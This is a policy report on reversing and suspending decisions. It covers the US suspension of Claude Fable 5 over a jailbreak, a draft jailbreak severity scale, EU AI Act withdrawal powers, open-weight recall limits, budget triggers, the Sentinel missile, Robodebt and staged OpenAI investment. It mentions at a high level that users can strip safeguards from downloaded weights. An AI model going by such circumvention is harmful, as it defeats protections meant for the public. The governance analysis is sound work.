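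The other terms, cited in the department's letter of 30 June, were Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on the release of current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "circumstances change". Anthropic separately promised officials early access to advanced models and their safeguards, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

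Testers can check the classifier by repeating the reported technique. Anthropic and its customers still can't predict another suspension, because "circumstances change" isn't something anyone can check. Outside observers also can't tell why the department lifted the controls, because it hadn't set a condition for lifting them beforehand.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Its levels run from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores to find its level. The last column applies the criteria to Amazon's report.

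| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do things that existing tools and other models do not allow | None, on Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It revealed several flaws, but Anthropic considers it narrow |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little effort to turn the technique into a working attack | Possibly high, since Anthropic called the jailbreak relatively simple |
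| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique | Low if the finders kept it secret, higher if a hostile group already had it |

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating, without being scored on the other criteria. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the finding that led the government to withdraw Fable 5 would receive that rating.

Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been rated serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

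The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of test. If testers give other models only the flaws that a jailbreak has already revealed, they may record a gain of zero and miss what the jailbreak could do with more effort. They should also try the jailbreak on targets where weaker models fail. If Fable 5 succeeded there, the gain would be above zero and the remaining criteria would count.

The criterion also depends on what other companies release. If one developer publishes a powerful model without safeguards, jailbreaks of comparable models add less to what attackers can already do, so those jailbreaks score lower. OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors creates a similar problem. A government using the scale should therefore also track what attackers can already do, because a low score may mean only that the danger is already widespread.

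Anthropic allows testers to raise the final level if the calculation seems to understate the risk, but never to lower it. This limits one kind of manipulation, though testers can still give low scores before the level is calculated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but warn that developers now grade jailbreaks of their own models and gain from understating their severity. They want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company.

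The scale could help signal when to suspend a model, but most of the rules for doing so are still missing. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The draft does not specify at which level a government may suspend a model, who would confirm the score or when the suspension would end. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, covers more of these points. It proposes that the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. Their response would then range from repairing the fault, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access.

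A complete rule could combine the two proposals. A government might require a repair at CJS-2, limit the model to verified users at CJS-3 and suspend it at CJS-4. Independent testers would confirm the level within two days, and the restriction would end once they could no longer reproduce the jailbreak above CJS-1. These numbers are only an illustration, but under such a rule Amazon's report would have led to a test before any worldwide suspension.

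In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for rating AI jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the system that security experts use to rate ordinary software flaws.

### Powers to withdraw AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets out, in advance, powers to stop AI systems. Two of the relevant articles apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit.

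| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that a person can override it or stop it safely | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 20 | Makers of high-risk systems | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that they have reason to think breaks the Act | The same dates as Article 14 |
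| 79 | National authorities | Order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk and breaks the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | The European Commission | Request that the maker of a general-purpose model reduce its risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall it | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 14 and 20 would originally have applied from August 2026 too, but the EU postponed them through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus.

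Article 93 is the closest equivalent to the US order because it covers general-purpose models such as Fable 5. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company and can make the company's commitments binding. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article does not repeat this requirement for its strongest measure, withdrawing a model. For a withdrawal, the Commission has to show only that the request is "necessary and appropriate", a vaguer condition. A company that ignores a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

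Article 79 is more precise. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days and must give its reasons. The company has a right to be heard, although in urgent cases this may come after the decision. It can end the matter by bringing the system into compliance. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict the system in its own country, and other EU countries and the Commission normally have three months to object.

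Fifteen working days, or three weeks, is longer than the controls on Fable 5 lasted. An authority can set a shorter deadline, and it should if attackers are already using a jailbreak. Even then, the company would learn what it had done wrong. A common severity scale would also be useful, since neither article specifies how dangerous a jailbreak must be before officials withdraw a model.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

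Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 in under five hours because it hosts the model and needed only to stop answering requests. Hosting the model also lets it install a new classifier for everyone.

Some developers instead publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model without contacting the developer again. If someone later finds a dangerous fault, the developer can remove the download page, much as PyPI blocked new installations of LiteLLM, but existing copies keep working. The developer cannot add a classifier to other people's machines, and users can remove safeguards or retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

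Governments can do somewhat more. Under the EU's definition, a recall can include disabling a system that users already have, and officials can order a known company to stop using one. They are unlikely to find every private copy, and they have no authority over copies in other countries. Publishing a dangerous model's weights belongs in R4, the irreversible class in Waghmare and Sufi's classification of agents' actions.

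Developers should finish the most demanding tests before they publish a model's weights. They could also host the model for several months first, so outsiders can look for faults while the developer can still withdraw it. This delays the benefits to researchers and businesses that need their own copies, so it makes most sense for models with dangerous abilities.

Some users want open weights because nobody can withdraw them. After the suspension, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe argued that if others control a country's infrastructure, they can also unplug it. A hospital with its own copy of a model would not have lost access to it on 12 June, but a criminal with a copy could also keep using a faulty model.

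Recalling a hosted model doesn't retrieve the answers it has already given, so anyone who had collected enough of Fable 5's answers to train another model could still use them.

### What customers did and what a fallback plan requires

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so many customers could probably return to whatever they had used the week before. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. But some businesses had adopted Fable 5 quickly. In its complaint, Legion called the model "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and claimed that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations (Gizmodo, *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*). Access returned before any judge had ruled, so a lawsuit was a poor way to restore service. If the government had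 issued the same order a year later, many more customers would have depended on the model.

The right substitute depends on what a customer might lose.

| What becomes unavailable | Substitute that would still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One model | An older model from the same company | It may do the work less well |
| Every model from one company | A model from another company | The customer needs a second contract and separate tests |
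| All US-hosted models, for users abroad | The customer's own copy of an open-weight model | The customer needs machines and staff to run it |

In June customers needed only the first of these. The second costs more but also protects them if a provider fails or raises its prices. The third is probably worthwhile only for organisations that cannot stop work, such as hospitals, or that governments may cut off for political reasons.

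A customer must first find out where it uses the suspended model. Greenberg Traurig recommends checking internal tools, agents and products from other suppliers, which may send requests to the model indirectly. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a business may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. The customer then needs to redirect those requests, check that the substitute complies with its contracts and data rules, and record when it switched and to which model.

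A company should test its substitute model before an outage. A law firm, for example, could save 300 documents that its lawyers have already checked and run them through both models every three months. It might decide beforehand that the substitute must get 95% of them right, and name the person who may order the switch. Otherwise, the firm would first discover the substitute's mistakes in its clients' documents.

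The firm also needs a condition for switching back, because a restored model may behave differently. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, so a customer that switched back without repeating its tests could have found some of its work going to a different model.

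## Public spending: automatic cuts, programme cancellation and the Robodebt refunds

The US government had published no threshold for suspending Claude Fable 5 and no condition for ending the suspension. Governments often write both into their own budget rules. A government can reverse a spending decision before it pays out the money, while a programme is under way, or after its officials have wrongly taken money from the public, and later reversals usually leave more to repair.

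### The US budget caps

U.S. Congress' *Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011), passed that August, capped discretionary spending, the part of the US budget Congress votes on each year, for ten years. If Congress approved more than a cap allowed, an automatic cut known as sequestration would follow within 15 days of the end of the session.

The Act's second trigger would impose automatic cuts, known as sequestration, if a committee of twelve members of Congress from both parties failed to agree on $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in further savings, according to the *Budget Control Act Summary and Timetable*. CSIS's *What Has the Budget Control Act of 2011 Meant for Defense* (2016) says the law delayed full enforcement until January 2013 to give Congress time to find an alternative. Sequestration takes much the same percentage from useful programmes as from wasteful ones. Its supporters hoped that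 neither party would let such crude cuts happen, but the committee failed to agree.

Congress then repeatedly changed the rule. The Congressional Research Service (2015), which advises Congress, describes the first three changes in this table.

| Law | What Congress changed |
|---|---|
| American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 | Reduced the first automatic cuts and moved them from 2 January to 1 March 2013 |
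| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | Raised the caps for 2014 and 2015 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | Raised the caps for 2016 and 2017 |
| Bipartisan Budget Acts of 2018 and 2019 | Raised the caps for 2018 to 2021 |

The Budget Control Act's automatic cuts took effect in 2013, and Congress relaxed the Act's spending caps for every remaining year. Congress could rewrite the Act whenever enough members disliked the result, and no Congress can prevent a later one from rewriting its laws. Investors have no such power over a stock exchange's rules for halting trading when prices fall.

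The caps may still have restrained spending. If Congress did nothing, the lower figure applied, so anyone who wanted more money had to win a vote for it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* notes that the first two laws also contained savings to offset the changes. Requiring an offset makes a threshold harder to relax than allowing a simple waiver, because the people asking for an exception must give something up.

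Some of the savings, however, were years away. The 2013 law prolonged the automatic cuts to mandatory spending, such as some payments under the health programme Medicare, until 2023, two years after the original caps expired. If a government spends an extra $60 billion now and promises to save $60 billion in ten years, its accounts balance on paper, but a later government can cancel the savings. An offset is more reliable if it takes effect at the same time as the exception.

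Sequestration cancels money that agencies have not yet spent, which Congress can easily replace by voting for more the next year. The interrupted work is harder to restore, because a laboratory that loses its funding for six months may lose its staff and a season's observations even if it later receives the full amount.

### The EU's escape clause

The European Union (EU) can let all member countries depart from its normal budget rules during a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the whole EU. Under those rules, set out in the Stability and Growth Pact, countries prepare budget plans for several years ahead, keep annual deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), and reduce public debt if it exceeds 60% of GDP. When the European Commission prepared to use this exception, known as the general escape clause, in 2020, it explained that a reform called the "Six-Pack" had introduced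 it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, declared that condition met on 20 March 2020, as COVID-19 closed businesses across Europe (*Activation of the general escape clause of the Stability and Growth Pact*, 2020). Finance ministers agreed three days later, according to EU Reporter's *Finance ministers agree to the use of the general escape clause* (2020). Agence Europe reports that this was the first time the EU had used the clause.

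The EU froze the requirements, but governments still submitted their plans and the European Commission still carried out its annual reviews, because the clause does not suspend the Pact's procedures. This was sensible, since officials who stop collecting information during a freeze have no good way to decide when to end it.

The clause specified when a suspension could begin but not exactly when it should end. In March 2021, a year after the suspension started, the Commission proposed that the "key quantitative criterion" for ending it should be whether economic activity had returned to its level at the end of 2019, according to EU Reporter's *Relaxation of fiscal rules extended to start of 2023*. Forecasts suggested this would happen around the middle of 2022, so the European Commission (2021) expected to deactivate the clause from 2023.

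The EU's economy had regained its earlier level by early 2022. But Russia then invaded Ukraine, energy prices rose sharply, and the EU kept the clause in force for another year. In March 2023 the Commission confirmed the clause would expire at the end of that year. Paolo Gentiloni, the economy commissioner, said it had cushioned the shocks of the pandemic and the war, as Table.Media's *Brussels announces end to suspension of debt rules* (2023) reports.

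The extension was defensible, because a test of recovery from the pandemic could not measure damage from a war. But it shows how a suspension can outlast its original reason. The EU could have ended the first suspension when the economy met the test and started a second for the war, with its own evidence and exit condition. Governments would have had the same freedom to spend, and the public could have judged each reason separately.

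Returning to the old rule was also difficult because public debt had grown. The Pact required governments to cut the part of their debt above 60% of GDP by about a twentieth each year. Suppose a country's debt rose from 100% to 120% of GDP during the suspension. Its required reduction would rise from 2% of GDP a year, (100 − 60)/20, to 3%, (120 − 60)/20. Full enforcement would have been harshest for the countries that had borrowed most in the crisis. The Commission considered it inappropriate simply to go back to the old rules, and in 2024 the EU adopted new ones that set a separate path for each country. The EU avoided the equivalent of Knight Capital's mistake, which was to restore old code without checking whether it was still safe under new conditions, but EU governments spent four years without knowing exactly which rule they would return to.

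### How the Nunn-McCurdy law works

Stopping a programme is harder once contractors are at work. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 sets cost limits for major US weapons programmes, and the Department of Defense must report to Congress when a programme exceeds them (Schwartz and O'Connor, *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, 2016). Each programme has an original baseline, which is its first approved estimate, and a current baseline, which the department may update. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes two kinds of breach.

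| Breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The department notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The programme ends unless the department certifies that it should continue |

Two baselines prevent a programme from avoiding the limit through a series of smaller increases. Suppose a missile's unit cost starts at $100 million and rises by 20% three times, with the department updating the current baseline after each rise. No single increase reaches 25%, but the third takes the unit cost to about $173 million, which is 73% above the original baseline and therefore a critical breach.

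A certification must confirm that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than those whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control further costs. The U.S. law also requires an analysis of what caused the increase, with supporting documents.

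This is a strong default because the programme ends if nobody acts, whereas most public programmes continue until somebody stops them. Its weakness is that the department that wants the weapon also decides whether to certify it.

### Why a cost per unit can mislead

The law uses two measures of average cost per weapon. One covers the whole cost of the programme, including development, and the other covers only the cost of buying the weapons. Both depend on how many weapons the department orders.

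| Plan | Weapons | Development | Price of each weapon | Total cost | Total per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | $10 billion | $100 million | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Half the order | 50 | $10 billion | $100 million | $15 billion | $300 million |
| Double the order, with overruns | 200 | $14 billion | $110 million | $36 billion | $180 million |

Halving the order causes a critical breach because the total cost per weapon, including development, rises by 50%, even though the programme costs $5 billion less. If the order is doubled instead, a 40% overrun in development causes no breach, because the price of each weapon has risen by only 10% and the total cost per weapon has fallen.

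The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* confirms that cuts to the number of weapons directly caused some breaches. In 2011 the department planned to ask Congress to relax several requirements for such cases. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, suggested that the department could also track research and development costs, because they do not change with the size of the order. In the example, tracking these costs would reveal the overrun hidden in the averages and show that halving the order had not caused an overrun in development.

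GAO found that nearly 40% of breaches occurred after the decision to start production, when managers have fewer options for restructuring a programme. In the reports the Congressional Research Service examined for 2012 to 2021, more than half of the breaches came in the production phase.

A late warning makes cancellation less attractive even to an impartial official, because the government cannot recover what it has already spent. Suppose a weapon is worth $15 billion to the country and its estimated total cost has risen from $10 billion to $18 billion. If the government has spent $2 billion, finishing will cost another $16 billion, so it should cancel. If it has spent $8 billion, finishing will cost only another $10 billion, so it should continue, even though the weapon will cost more in total than it is worth.

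### The Sentinel missile

The US Air Force plans to replace its ageing Minuteman III nuclear missiles with a new missile called Sentinel. The Air Force notified Congress of a critical cost breach on 18 January 2024, according to the Department of Defense. It had estimated the overrun at 37%, but a later review raised the figure to 81%.

ExchangeMonitor's *DOD to restructure Sentinel program* (2024) reports a new estimate of $140.9 billion. This is 81% above the September 2020 estimate, which must therefore have been about $78 billion (140.9/1.81). A rise of roughly $19 billion would have been enough for a critical breach, and the actual rise was about $63 billion. The new estimate also excluded the missile's warhead, which the National Nuclear Security Administration expected to cost another $15.9 billion, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

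DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review* states that the Sentinel missile programme had to end unless the under secretary for acquisition certified it. William LaPlante, who held that post, certified it in July 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%* adds that the department expected a delay of at least three years, up from two, and that the Air Force would apparently have to find all the extra money itself.

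The department withdrew the approval it had given Sentinel in 2020 for the engineering and manufacturing phase. According to Janes' *LGM-35A Sentinel missile programme EMD certification revoked amid Nunn-McCurdy budget breach*, this in effect returned the missile to the design stage, although development could continue. The withdrawal rolled back the programme's official status but could not recover the money or time already spent.

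The main dispute is over alternatives to Sentinel. The department concluded that nothing cheaper could meet its requirement for 400 missiles through 2070. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, accused the department of "willful avoidance of alternatives" in the group's *Sentinel ICBM Costs "Unacceptable and Unsustainable," Say Critics*. The group considers Sentinel redundant as well as expensive.

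The result depends heavily on the requirement. A plan to keep 300 missiles, or to extend the life of Minuteman III by only 15 years, might cost far less, but it would fail the test if the requirement is 400 missiles until 2070. Officials could apply the test honestly and still never ask whether the country needs that many missiles for that long. If a certification also included the cost of meeting a smaller requirement, Congress could decide whether the difference was worth paying for.

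Outsiders cannot easily check the department's reasoning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Price of the Sentinel Nuclear Weapons Program Keeps Going Up* criticises the department for not publishing its analysis of why costs had risen. The department has to keep some details of a nuclear missile secret, but it could probably explain poor estimates or construction costs without revealing them.

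### Whether the law restrains programmes that survive

The Department of Defense counted 24 breaches of all kinds between 2014 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cancellations are much rarer. The department ended the Navy Area missile defence programme in 2001 and the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 after critical breaches. The ratio of cancellations to breaches is misleading, because one programme can breach the limits several times and the department may later cancel a certified programme for another reason.

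Critics think the threat of cancellation is no longer effective. *How Congress Can Improve Oversight of Weapons Programs*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, cites an earlier count of 24 critical breaches as evidence that the law does not deter overspending. *Amend the Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* objects that Congress usually learns of a breach only after costs have grown, and that the defence secretary can save a programme no matter how far it is over budget or behind schedule.

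The number of breaches is weak evidence about deterrence because it leaves out programmes whose managers controlled costs to avoid one. GAO reports that the military's Joint Staff introduced a "trip wire" process to examine rising costs so that programmes could respond. But managers approaching a threshold can also delay bad news or keep an estimate just below it, and the number of breaches alone doesn't show whether this is more common than controlling costs.

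The law's defenders have a better argument in Sentinel, where the review more than doubled the estimated overrun and led the department to restructure the programme. A trigger can therefore be useful even if the programme survives, because it forces a new estimate. This achieves less than ending bad programmes, and the department could get the same information earlier by ordering independent estimates at fixed dates.

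Setting a new baseline after certification also raises the threshold for the next breach. If Sentinel's new baseline were $140.9 billion and the number of missiles stayed the same, costs could approach $176 billion, about 126% above the 2020 estimate, before the next critical breach. A new baseline is necessary because a programme measured against an unrealistic estimate would be permanently in breach. But Congress should still receive comparisons with the first estimate, and a second critical breach should need approval from someone outside the department.

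### Robodebt's averaging error

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme reversed past welfare payments by demanding money from recipients on the grounds that they had been overpaid. The scheme was automated but used no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division. The government later had to reverse the scheme.

Australian law bases many benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers covered longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these figures with what people had declared and asked them to explain any difference. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and calculated a debt.

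Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$150. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$600 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

| While she was out of work | Actual income | Averaged income |
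|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She owes nothing, but the system bills her A$5,525. It could also add a 10% penalty, as if she had failed to report her income. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or become irregular. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had warned about this error in 2017.

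Human Services had long treated a difference between two sets of records as a reason to investigate, which was reasonable. According to the official inquiry, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officers used to examine about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and ask employers for details where necessary. From September 2016 the automated scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week, and the department treated a difference between the records as enough evidence for a debt.

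The system also made people prove that they owed nothing, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In trials in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond, partly because the department had old addresses. The system treated silence as confirmation of the average. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those processed through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

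### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes some of the clearest warnings, which came from lawyers, staff, charities and a tribunal.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not comply with the law | They leave averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet |
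| 2014 | In a departmental analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differ from debts calculated by hand | They continue developing the scheme |
| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal decides that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | They neither appeal nor stop |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice reaches the same conclusion | They never have the advice finalised |
| 27 March 2019 | The government's own solicitors doubt the legal basis | They take five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
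| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General finds that averaging alone is not enough | They inform the minister 35 days later |

The 95% figure does not show how large the errors were, but it should have been enough to prevent a scheme that relied on averages. The legal warnings were even more serious, because better software could not have made the debts lawful.

The scheme had no mechanism to stop it automatically after a set number of errors or adverse decisions. Human Services was supposed to refer important tribunal decisions to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, but Human Services usually corrected the individual debt and carried on. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other people whose debts had been calculated by averaging their income could not easily learn that someone had won.

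When a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. Each correction like this helped one person but removed a chance to expose the fault in all the other debts. A tribunal or department should therefore record why decisions are reversed as well as how many are. For example, three decisions against the same method could freeze its use until senior lawyers had reviewed it.

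From February to August 2017 the department paused part of the scheme, suspending averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not completed their review. It also added a manual step before averaging. Neither change required evidence of a person's real income in each fortnight, so the main error remained when averaging resumed.

The warnings were unwelcome because officials were under pressure to deliver the A$1.7 billion that the government expected the wider package of measures to save over five years. The Royal Commission also found that in 2017 officials had misled the Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints against the government. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An outside investigation offers little protection if the people under investigation choose which documents the investigator sees.

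Robodebt did not deliver the expected savings. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Commission, quoted its estimate that running, suspending and winding back the scheme had cost about A$971 million, or A$565 million net. The Commission concluded that abandoning or drastically revising Robodebt in early 2017 would have avoided much of the hardship and expense.

### A quick halt and a long repair

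Once ministers accepted the Solicitor-General's opinion, the scheme was easy to stop. According to his diary, the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, told the department on 8 November 2019 to stop using the tax data to raise debts. On 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. The government closed the whole scheme on 30 June 2020.

On the day of the announcement, people with averaged debts began a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the case about money it had wrongly collected. The government then promised to refund what people had paid on about 470,000 debts and to cancel unpaid debts. The Royal Commission reports that the government refunded A$746 million to 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

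The Federal Court later gave slightly different totals. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Officials could therefore cancel roughly A$1 billion in claims without refunding anyone. The money collected averaged almost A$2,000 for each person who had paid.

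A refund returns the money but does not undo the harm a person suffered while without it. Someone may have missed rent, borrowed at high interest or become ill from the stress. The government had records of who had paid, but not of those losses. Witnesses also told the Royal Commission about people who had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt demands.

| What the scheme did | What the government could do | When |
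|---|---|---|
| Raised new debts | Order staff to stop | November 2019 |
| Recorded debts people had not paid | Set them to zero | After May 2020 |
| Collected money | Refund it | After May 2020 |
| Caused financial loss and distress | Pay compensation | 2022, and again from 2026 |
| Contributed to deaths | Compensate relatives who became mentally ill as a result | Probably from 2028 |

The first settlement, approved in 2021, provided about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the people suing had not seen when they settled. The documents supported a more serious allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the settlement in September 2024.

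The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. Including legal fees and administration, the government may pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of the first settlement and the refunds. With fuller disclosure in 2021, one settlement might have been enough.

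The new settlement offers fixed payments as well as individual assessments, because measuring each person's loss is slow. People can generally take A$1,750 without proving further loss if the government collected money from them on unlawful debts. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand for payment harmed them. Anyone eligible for either payment can instead ask for an individual assessment, which requires evidence but may lead to a larger sum. Compensation for a recognised psychiatric illness, for example, can reach A$50,000.

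Fixed payments undercompensate some people and overcompensate others, but they avoid spending large sums on assessing small claims. Gordon Legal, the law firm running the settlement, expects administration to cost about A$57 million. That is about A$455 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants reported by SBS, even though many will choose the fixed payment. Fully investigating every A$1,750 claim would leave less money for compensation or require the government to pay more.

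Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. Individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the minister stopped income averaging.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would have officials act on warnings sooner. It recommended that the tribunal publish important decisions, and that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. It also proposed that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that officials stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue.

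Pausing collection works like a quarantine, because the claim stays on record but the person keeps the money until somebody has checked the claim. A mistake then costs much less to correct. But the pause protects only people who dispute a debt, and most people in the 2015 trials never replied. To protect them as well, an official would need to find evidence of their actual fortnightly income before raising the debt. The automated scheme was cheap because it skipped that work, which would have made it impossible to process 20,000 people a week with so few staff.

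## Investment in stages: the financing of OpenAI

A company that builds a data centre nobody needs can't get a refund, so careful investors try to keep some choices open before they pay. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, both divided their largest promised investments in OpenAI into stages.

### What it is worth to wait

The theory comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Developers can still build on preserved land later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once they have built. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the choice open therefore has a value, even to a planner who is indifferent to risk, if better information will arrive later. In *Investment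 Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their average will choose irreversible projects too readily.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). They treated the chance to invest as an option, a right but not an obligation to buy something. A company that invests today gives up its option to wait, and should count the loss of that option as a cost of the project.

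Suppose a project costs 100 million now and will be worth either 180 million or 40 million next year, with equal odds. The company discounts next year's money by 10% and has four choices.

| Choice | Calculation | Value today (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | (0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 40)/1.1 − 100 | 0 |
| Wait, then pay 100 only if the news is good | 0.5 × (180 − 100)/1.1 | 36.4 |
| Pay 30 now, and 80 next year only if the news is good | 0.5 × (180 − 80)/1.1 − 30 | 15.5 |
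| Invest now, with a right to resell for 60 | (0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60)/1.1 − 100 | 9.1 |

Waiting is worth the most because the company pays nothing if the news is bad. This advantage grows with uncertainty. If the two outcomes were 220 million and 0, the average would stay the same and investing now would still be worth nothing, but waiting would be worth 54.5 million.

Paying in stages costs 110 million in the good case, 10 million more than paying at once, but it is still the better plan because the company can stop after losing 30 million. Instalments do little for an investor who must pay them all. If the company had to make the second payment whatever it had learned, the plan would be worth −2.7 million.

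### When waiting loses

Waiting is worth 36.4 million only if the project is certain to be available next year. If there is a 60% chance that a rival takes it first, waiting is worth 40% as much, or 14.5 million. Paying in stages is then better, provided that the company's first 30 million secures the project. The two plans are worth the same when the chance of losing the project to a rival is 57.5%.

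Waiting also loses its advantage if only those who have invested receive the news. The company would then know no more next year than it does now. It would pay 100 million for something worth 110 million on average, an expected gain worth 9.1 million today. Under the staged plan, the company gets the news by making the first payment, so that plan, worth 15.5 million, is now the best of the four.

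Good sites with enough electricity are scarce, and nobody can be sure how a larger model will perform, or what customers will pay for it, until somebody has trained it. AI investors therefore have good reasons to commit some money early, but not necessarily all of it.

### SoftBank's deadline

SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out the terms of the agreement it signed with OpenAI on 31 March 2025. SoftBank would invest up to $40 billion, and could bring in other investors for $10 billion of that. It would pay the first $10 billion in April. The second payment, planned for December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI's for-profit arm had by then reorganised how it shared profits among investors, and $10 billion if it had not. In certain circumstances the deadline would move to early 2026.

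Fortune (2025) reported that if OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank could reduce its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion, and OpenAI could look for other investors to make up the difference. This gave OpenAI an incentive to restructure quickly, and in October it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). It had paid $7.5 billion in April, and other investors contributed $11 billion, so OpenAI received $41 billion in all, slightly more than the original maximum.

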